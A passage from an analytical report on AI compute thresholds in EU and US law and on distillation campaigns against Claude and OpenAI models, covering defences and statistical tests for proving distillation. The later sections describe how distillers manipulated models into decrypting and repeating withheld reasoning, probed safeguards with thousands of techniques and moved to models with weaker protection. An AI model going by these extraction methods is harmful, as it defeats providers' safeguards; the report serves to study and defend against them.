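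The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ figure without a new Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation that, according to Mayer Brown (2026), aimed to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other rules, but the threshold still appears to be 10²⁵.

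California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model's developer must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

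New York's RAISE Act now defines a frontier model in the same way. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the entire original article and has no clause on distilled models. Under the bill, the threshold does not apply until January 1, 2027.

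The 10²⁶ figure comes from the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the vetoed SB 1047. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not say whether fine-tuning counted, and that the bill apparently would have counted it only if the original model was already above the threshold. A developer might have stopped a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and called the rest fine-tuning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act close that gap by counting the compute for original training and fine-tuning together.

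### A teacher and its student

Suppose a company trains Oak, a model with 400 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. A rival trains Acorn, a model with 30 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The rival then buys 50 billion tokens of Oak's answers and trains Acorn on those too.

For standard language models, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six operations per weight consist of about two to predict each token and about four to work out how the weights should change. A model that is only writing text skips the second part, so generating a token takes about 2 × P operations.

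| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training Oak | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Training Acorn on ordinary text | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Training Acorn on Oak's answers | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) | 9 × 10²¹ |
| Generating Oak's answers | 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) | 4 × 10²² |

Acorn's own training therefore comes to 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Adding the compute Oak used to write the answers raises the total to 4.1 × 10²³, and adding Oak's training raises it to 3.6 × 10²⁵, almost all of it from Oak's training.

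| Rule | What it counts for Acorn | Acorn's total | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Acorn's training | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Above |
| EU, systemic risk | Acorn's training and the generation of private data | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | Below |
| California SB 53 | Acorn's training, including fine-tuning | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as California | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ | Below |

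None of these rules uses the largest total. If the EU used it, Acorn would be well above the threshold for systemic risk. California and New York would still not cover Acorn, because Oak itself is below 10²⁶.

At the computing prices used earlier, training Oak would cost about $25 million and training Acorn about $250,000. Oak's answers would cost the rival up to another $250,000 at the price RAND cited in 2024. These figures leave out salaries and failed attempts.

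### What stays out of the count

The Commission generally says providers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that the developer later discards. If Acorn's maker had kept only one in ten of Oak's answers, generating all of them would have taken 4 × 10²³ operations, and Acorn's total would have been 7.7 × 10²³. The Commission excludes the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. It also excludes failed experiments and the training of any teacher used in distillation.

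If the rival had made Acorn by cutting down a copy of Oak's weights and training the result further, the guidelines would add Oak's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to Acorn's total. Because the rival used Oak's answers instead, they add only the compute used to generate those answers. The EU's count therefore includes the compute behind a capability that passes from one model to the next as weights, but omits most of it when the capability passes as text. This omission is the last premise of the argument against artifact-based controls, and it is part of official guidance.

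The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but counting it in full would cause problems. Training a model on a single page of Oak's writing would add all 3.6 × 10²⁵ of Oak's training operations to that model's total, so the rule would need to set a minimum amount of teacher-written text. A distiller would also have to know how much compute was used to train the teacher, which the teacher's maker may keep secret.

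Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a teacher model above the compute threshold, never sells it, and releases only a distilled student below the threshold. This might not avoid the EU's rules, because the Commission treats a provider's further development of a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model. It also counts a model as on the market if the provider uses it internally for something essential to a product. Either rule might apply to an unreleased teacher, although a student with its own pre-training run looks more like a new model. California and New York avoid part of this problem by defining a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, whether or not it was released.

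New York's original distillation clause would not have covered Acorn. That clause, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Acorn's teacher, Oak, is too small to be a frontier model under that act. Even if Oak had been large enough, Acorn's training run cost $250,000, a twentieth of the threshold.

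The original act also placed its duties only on "large developers", companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A newcomer that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have had no duties. The clause on distilled models would mainly have affected leading companies that distilled their own models, so its removal in 2026 opened a smaller gap than it might seem. The amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and a newcomer is unlikely to meet that either.

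### The one-third rule for modified models

If Oak's maker publishes the weights, another company can fine-tune them directly. Under the EU guidelines, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test applies only to other companies, since the original provider's own changes remain part of the same model.

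For Oak, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all of Oak's weights on 50 billion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²³

operations, which is 1% of the amount that would trigger the rule. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Training Oak once on the biology documents from *Deep Ignorance* would use 0.003% of the trigger amount.

A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the 50-billion-token job would still use less than 4% of that amount.

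The Commission made the rule relative because the same data takes more compute to train into a larger model. It admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It puts duties on those who make large modifications because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive training will change the risks. By implication, Oak's maker should foresee smaller modifications and include them in its own assessment, much as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it leaves nobody with a duty to examine a particular modified copy. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning above 15% instead, but that would not change this here, because 15% of Oak's training compute is 45 times what the 50-billion-token job uses.

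California's law has a similar gap. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

### How much compute developers can save

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how four techniques could help a developer stay below a compute threshold without giving up performance. They caution that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure savings in compute.

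| Technique | Estimated effect | Their proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 15% more compute gives a measurable general improvement | Count fine-tuning once it passes 15% |
| Reusing a trained model, including by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover any student of a covered teacher, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
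| Using more computation per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times the training compute | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

The tenfold saving from reuse is better read as an upper estimate. In an experiment that compared distilled models with ordinary ones, the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the larger figures only compare the sizes of teachers and students. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it learned from. A smaller student doesn't necessarily save training compute, because it must also perform as well as a model that would have taken more compute to train.

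The two proposed fixes for distillation give opposite results for Acorn. If the EU covered every student of a covered teacher, Acorn would be covered because Oak is, but applying this rule depends on finding out which model was the teacher. If the EU instead lowered the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ operations, Acorn would still fall below it at 4.1 × 10²³. This rule requires knowing only that the developer used distillation, but it treats a student of a weak teacher the same as a student of Oak.

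Expansion matters most for models just below a threshold. Cedar, the hypothetical model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, is below the EU's threshold. If its maker had built it by adding new weights to a smaller trained model, Pistillo and Villalobos would apply a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁴ on their most cautious estimate, and Cedar would exceed both.

Extra computation per answer is the hardest of the four to regulate, because it happens after training and the user may control it. Acorn uses about 6 × 10¹³ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. A thousand attempts would take one A100 chip about three minutes at its rated speed, and longer in practice. By Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, that many attempts could make Acorn perform like a model trained with around 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

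The gains from using more computation per answer depend on having some way to pick out the best attempt. This is easier in mathematics and coding, where the gains continue for longer. In those fields, using 100,000 to a million times the usual computation per answer can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. No current law counts the computation customers use to run a finished model. Pistillo and Villalobos would add it to the total, but concede that regulators would struggle to monitor it, since hundreds of models had already used more than 10²³ training operations by the end of 2024.

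### Why equal totals can hide unequal models

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it usually meant a more capable model. In a 2025 article co-written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI argued that this relationship was breaking down.

One problem is that some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which likely took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. That training, together with more compute for each answer, raised the model's score from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a standard mathematics test. According to Epoch AI, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. EU rules count reasoning training but weight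 every operation equally, so Cedar's maker could add a tenth to its training compute through reasoning training and still be below 10²⁵ operations.

Reasoning training may also become a larger part of the total. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for it had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training made up most of the total, the threshold would measure something quite different from what legislators had in mind when they set it.

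The totals also leave out some of the compute that developers use. Besides distillation and synthetic data, Epoch AI discusses reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong reward model. Training and running reward models can take a lot of compute, but the EU guidelines explicitly exclude their training from the total.

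The third problem is that people use models through products, which can do more than the model alone. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files and programming tools, which makes it much better at programming without further training. A compute threshold treats the model the same with or without those tools. To account for them, a regulator would have to examine the whole product, and the maker of the product may not be the maker of the model.

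Epoch AI thinks regulators could account for improvements in pre-training methods by updating the thresholds periodically. It doubts this would be enough for the other changes, because nobody knows how much each use of compute adds to capability or how the different uses interact.

### Faster algorithms and scattered training

Even if everyone used the same training methods, those methods would keep improving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year at the low end, a developer could match Oak with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still above the EU threshold. At the high end, the developer could do so without a teacher using 6 × 10²³ operations, which is below the threshold and not much more than Acorn's total.

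If the aim is to cover a fixed dangerous capability, these estimates are a reason to lower thresholds over time. The EU instead aims to cover the most advanced models, and the Commission says this category does not refer to a fixed level of capability. As the leading models improve, that definition points towards a higher threshold, so one threshold can't serve both aims for long. If the EU raises its threshold, a model as capable as Oak could drop out of the category after a few years, although it would be no less dangerous than before.

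Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much stricter system than any law now in force. Governments would ban training above a threshold and gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. The threshold would work only if training advanced models required large, monitored clusters of chips, and if any model someone could train below the threshold were safe.

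Much can depend on the second condition, as in Acorn's case. A hundred A100s could do all of Acorn's training in about five months at their rated speed, or in about a year at 40% of that speed. Inspectors looking for enormous data centres could easily miss a cluster of that size, so the system would have to rely on Acorn being harmless.

Distributed training threatens the first condition. If Oak's maker could train it across many small clusters connected over the internet, each site might look permissible to an inspector. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Distributing the training doesn't change Oak's legal total. It takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations whether the chips are in one building or a hundred, and an honest developer would report the same number. Today's laws depend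 on developers' own figures, so distributed training mainly helps developers who want to conceal their training.

Algorithmic progress can undermine both conditions, because it allows smaller clusters to train more capable models. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some AI research. This erosion matters much less for a reporting threshold than for a ban, because a missed report doesn't necessarily lead to a disaster and regulators can revise the threshold.

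### Testing the first-filter defence

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by defending thresholds as a first filter, provided the filter selects the right models. Epoch AI criticises thresholds but defends them in a similar way, and it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

The EU's filter selects Oak but not Acorn, and excluding Acorn may be correct. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, as in Pistillo and Villalobos's upper estimate, Acorn should perform about as well as an ordinary model trained with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the factor is 2.5, the equivalent is about 9 × 10²³. Both figures are below the EU's threshold, so judging by overall ability, Acorn is probably not one of the models the Commission wanted to examine.

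The defence is weaker if Acorn's maker wants only one skill. The savings estimates describe performance across many tasks, but a distiller can use all 50 billion tokens on one subject. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student came within about seven points of its teacher on a mathematics competition. By the Commission's formula, pre-training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. If a student could do as well at breaking into networks, the filter would miss it.

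A threshold low enough to catch Acorn would be nearly useless as a filter. The Commission's examples include a language model with just one billion weights whose training took 6.5 × 10²³ operations, more than Acorn's. Counting the teacher's training would pick out Acorn much more precisely, but would also pick out a student that had learned from Oak's answers only how to fill in tax forms.

In principle, EU law could also cover Acorn on the basis of its capabilities. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models belongs in the systemic-risk category regardless of its compute, and its provider has the corresponding duties. But a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or is a very large modification of a model already in the category. Acorn's maker could therefore have duties under the Act without having to tell the Commission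 that Acorn exists. The Commission would have to discover Acorn's capabilities itself or hear about them from its scientific panel.

The American filters don't cover Oak either. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour keeping a compute threshold, even if it selects the wrong models.

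For now, Oak's maker is the company best placed to notice Acorn, because it sells the answers and can see who is buying 50 billion tokens of them.

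## Blocking distillation and proving that it happened

Oak's maker would easily notice one customer buying 50 billion tokens of answers, but real distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts, many opened under false names, and some buy the answers second-hand. American AI companies have tried to stop them from collecting the outputs they need to copy a capability into a new model. The companies and the US government have also tried to show which Chinese models were trained on those outputs.

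### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of covertly collecting answers from its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

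A single request from such a campaign looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many people might send that once, but the distillers sent variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. They also reacted quickly when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, with MiniMax moving nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

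The campaigns had grown a great deal by the summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives these counts for five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
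| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In two weeks, DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But one training example may take dozens of exchanges, because a model working on a programming task sends a new request after almost every step. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training software. Still, if only one in a hundred of Alibaba's exchanges yielded a usable example, it had 1.5 million, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

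Some of the developers used questions written by other people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

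Account bans slowed these campaigns but didn't end them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The White House addressed distillation in a memorandum in April 2026. In July, the debate focused on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had required an export licence for Fable 5. If Kratsios is right, some of the capability that the licence was meant to keep in the country left through the model's ordinary answers.

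In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

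Anthropic's account from the same month gives limited support for the claim about Fable. It mentions a single distillation case involving a model of Fable's class. Of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude in the ten-day sample, the vast majority went to Opus, a less powerful line of models. The one attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes in any detail was Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic's account doesn't contradict the agencies, which may have other evidence, but it doesn't show how much of K3 came from Fable.

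### Sources that came out after the model they trained

The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with model release dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but it released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then, and perhaps a third model if "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all three after the period the agencies give.

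The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several successors to V3 later that year, and these later models could have been trained on the outputs of most of the models on the list. If so, the agencies may be right to accuse DeepSeek but wrong about when the campaign ended.

The dates undermine one of the agencies' arguments. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek published that figure in its technical report on the original V3, before any Claude, Gemini or Grok model on the list existed, so any unreported saving from distillation would have had to come from OpenAI's models. The figure was incomplete anyway, since it covered only the computing for the final training run and not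 the research before it. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had told the journal's reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web.

The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could distil that model on its own computers without fraudulent accounts, so the list can't be read as a list of thefts.

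### How much of China's progress distillation explains

American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The fullest evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

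The documents show that distillation is common and often done openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers published a similar method in April 2025, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

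The Chinese government encourages distillation too, mainly to spread cheap AI through manufacturing. It does not tell companies to distil American models, according to AsiaOne. Many of the documents also describe small or specialised models, so they are better evidence that distillation is widespread than that it closed the gap at the frontier.

The three agencies go further than the official Reuters quoted. They call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. A developer might spend heavily on distillation to finish a few months sooner. Anthropic claims more modestly that China's advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an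 interest in the question because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how good the same Chinese models would have been without the outputs of American models. The new defences could provide a rough test. If the defences work and distillation was the main reason for China's progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen over the next few releases. But Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, weeks after the companies announced their defences, so those rules could also explain a wider gap.

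### How the companies guard reasoning

Most of the new defences protect reasoning traces, since student models learn more from them than from summaries. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to customers' software, which returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Customers can't read it, but distillers found ways to alter the rest of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt its own reasoning and print it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort against OpenAI's models that began in early July. The operators manipulated the model into repeating what it was supposed to withhold, without breaking any encryption or reaching stored conversations.

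As *Preserved thinking* explains, Anthropic responds by checking that the encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the system returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The rule first applied only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. This left a gap, because the proxy services also use credentials stolen from established companies. For its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the rule to every account.

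On several models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. A distiller who loses an account therefore can't reuse its encrypted transcripts from a new, unlinked one.

A second defence is a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. 许 reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Even so, most of the requests it blocks could be legitimate, because distillation is rare. Suppose one request in ten thousand comes from a distiller and the classifier catches them all. Out of a million requests, it would block 100 from distillers and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 from everyone else. This is one reason to judge whole accounts and networks rather than single requests. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to a particular organisation before acting,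 instead of banning them one at a time.

Anthropic also places tighter usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts. Since September 24, it has charged customers for blocked requests, provided the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

OpenAI also trains its models to resist extraction and runs classifiers on both requests and answers. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the classifiers also inspect the instructions a model sends to outside tools, in case the model has copied its reasoning into them. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system drops the reasoning that followed that message.

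### What the defences achieved

Anthropic announced in October that early evidence showed distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying measurement that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

A fall of that size would seriously hinder a company that wants to copy Claude's reasoning in every field, but it would matter less to someone who wants one skill. If the reduction had applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 to 15 million would still have revealed Claude's reasoning, and *s1* reports a large gain in mathematics from a thousand examples. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its figure would fall if some distillers moved to accounts or resellers it hasn't identified and kept collecting data.

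OpenAI instead measured how often attacks it staged itself succeeded. The share of attempts that extracted reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, in tests using six attacking models, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). An attacker will choose whichever route works better on a given model, which took about two attempts per success on GPT-6 Astra and takes about 111 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

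An average over many attacks can still make a defence look stronger than it is. Anthropic caught one developer sending over twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 24 requests in a test of that size would succeed. The defence then depends on how soon the company notices and blocks the techniques that worked, which OpenAI's percentages don't measure. Both companies have some evidence of fast enforcement. Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack, and OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

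The defences have also pushed some distillers to other models. When Zhipu failed to get what it wanted from Fable, its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's protection is much less useful if distillers can use a rival's model of similar ability.

### Who pays for the protection

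These measures also burden honest customers. Developers often edit earlier messages for good reasons, such as to shorten a long conversation or give a model new tools partway through a task. Under Anthropic's rule, they have to rewrite that software or let Claude lose its earlier reasoning, which can make it use many more tokens. Customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

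O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an AI system works alone for hours, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has gone off course, and someone who sees only a summary may notice too late. The objection has some force, because a defence against one safety problem makes another worse. OpenAI and Anthropic can still read the full reasoning, but they don't know what each customer's system was supposed to be doing.

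Companies also lose revenue when they block distillers. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of business from them, according to 许. It admits that incentives in the industry often discourage blocking, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A company that is short of revenue, or whose models are not the distillers' first choice, has a good commercial reason not to block them.

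### Making the answers less useful

Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, customers still have to receive the answers, which can be used for distillation. Researchers have tried to alter answers so that people can still use them but student models learn less from them. In their advisory, the three agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation.

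*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of such defences on three benchmarks, with discouraging results. In 26 of the 27 combinations, distillation stayed at least 93% as effective as it was without any defence, and in a few the student did slightly better. The exception was removing the worked reasoning from answers, which cut effectiveness to 46% on a set of mathematics problems. That supports the companies' decision to concentrate on reasoning. Results could differ for other pairs of models, because the teacher and student both came from the Qwen family. The distiller also made no effort to get around the defences.

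A distiller who makes an effort can recover more of a model's ability. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah (2026) let the student give extra weight to the most valuable examples, and it recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests suggest. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences are weaker once students are trained further.

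The agencies' recommendation can also harm customers who are wrongly suspected. They may rely on a subtly worse answer without realizing it, whereas if they were blocked, they would know that something had gone wrong and could complain.

### From suspicious accounts to a suspect model

Anthropic has good evidence of who sent the requests. In February it cited IP addresses, payment methods, request metadata and tips from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans.

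This evidence connects a company to a set of requests, but it does not show that a particular model learned from the answers. The company might have discarded them or used them only for comparison. The evidence is also missing when a developer buys transcripts from somebody else, as SenseTime did, because the developer then has no accounts to trace. To connect a model to its teacher, investigators need to test whether the model was trained on the teacher's outputs.

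The most discussed test for distillation uses a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in a model's text. Before each new word, a common design uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in two. The model slightly favours one half, known as the green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the preference by counting green words. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference without its developer knowing.

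Suppose Oak's maker had watermarked Oak's answers so that half the vocabulary was green each time. It takes n words written by Acorn, counts the green ones, g, and calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count is from an even split. If 5,200 of 10,000 words are green, z is 4. A model that had never met the watermark would score that high about once in 30,000 tests. If the sample were only 1,000 words with the same 52% green, z would be about 1.3, and roughly one innocent model in ten would do as well. The calculation treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, so the investigators first have to remove repeated phrases.

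In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that, with access to a student model's weights, they could detect that it had been trained on watermarked text. The chance of a false match was less than one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) found methods that a distiller could use to remove inherited watermarks completely, one of them with little loss of what the student had learned.

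Watermarks are also harder to hide in code and mathematics, the subjects distillers want most, because the model often has only one sensible choice for the next word. A company can't add a watermark to answers it has already sold. And a positive result doesn't reveal how the text reached the student, since the developer might have collected it from public web pages, which contain a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT. A company could narrow down the source by using a different key for each group of suspicious accounts, so that the pattern in the student would point to the accounts that received the answers.

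Oak's maker could also test for distillation without a watermark. For each question from a suspicious account, it keeps the answer it sent and has Oak generate another that it never sends. Later it checks which of the two Acorn assigns a higher probability. If Acorn was never trained on the delivered answers, they should score higher about half the time, because only chance determined which answer was sent. If they scored higher for 560 out of 1,000 questions, the probability of a result at least that high by chance would be less than one in 10,000. The test needs Acorn's probabilities, which usually means having its weights, and it would weaken if the distiller had rewritten the answers before training.

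Other evidence is easier to collect but proves less:

| Test | What investigators need | What a match would show | Risk of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The secret key and plenty of the suspect's text | The suspect learned from the teacher's text, by some route | Can be calculated |
| Sent and unsent answers | The teacher's records and the suspect's probabilities | The suspect learned from those particular answers | Can be calculated |
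| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | One model is a modified copy of the other, or both share an ancestor | Can be calculated for some tests |
| Similar wording or mistakes | Access to both models | The two models resemble each other | No dependable figure |

Weight comparisons are the most mature of these. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 210 pairs of open-weight models and identified every pair with a common origin. But such tests miss distillation, so they would find no connection between Acorn and Oak.

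Similar wording is the weakest evidence of distillation, because a model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from public text. An investigator who questioned Kimi over the internet while Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude might have been testing Claude instead, and the answers would then have matched Claude's regardless of what Kimi was trained on. Only a test on downloaded weights avoids this problem.

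### The Treasury's watermarks

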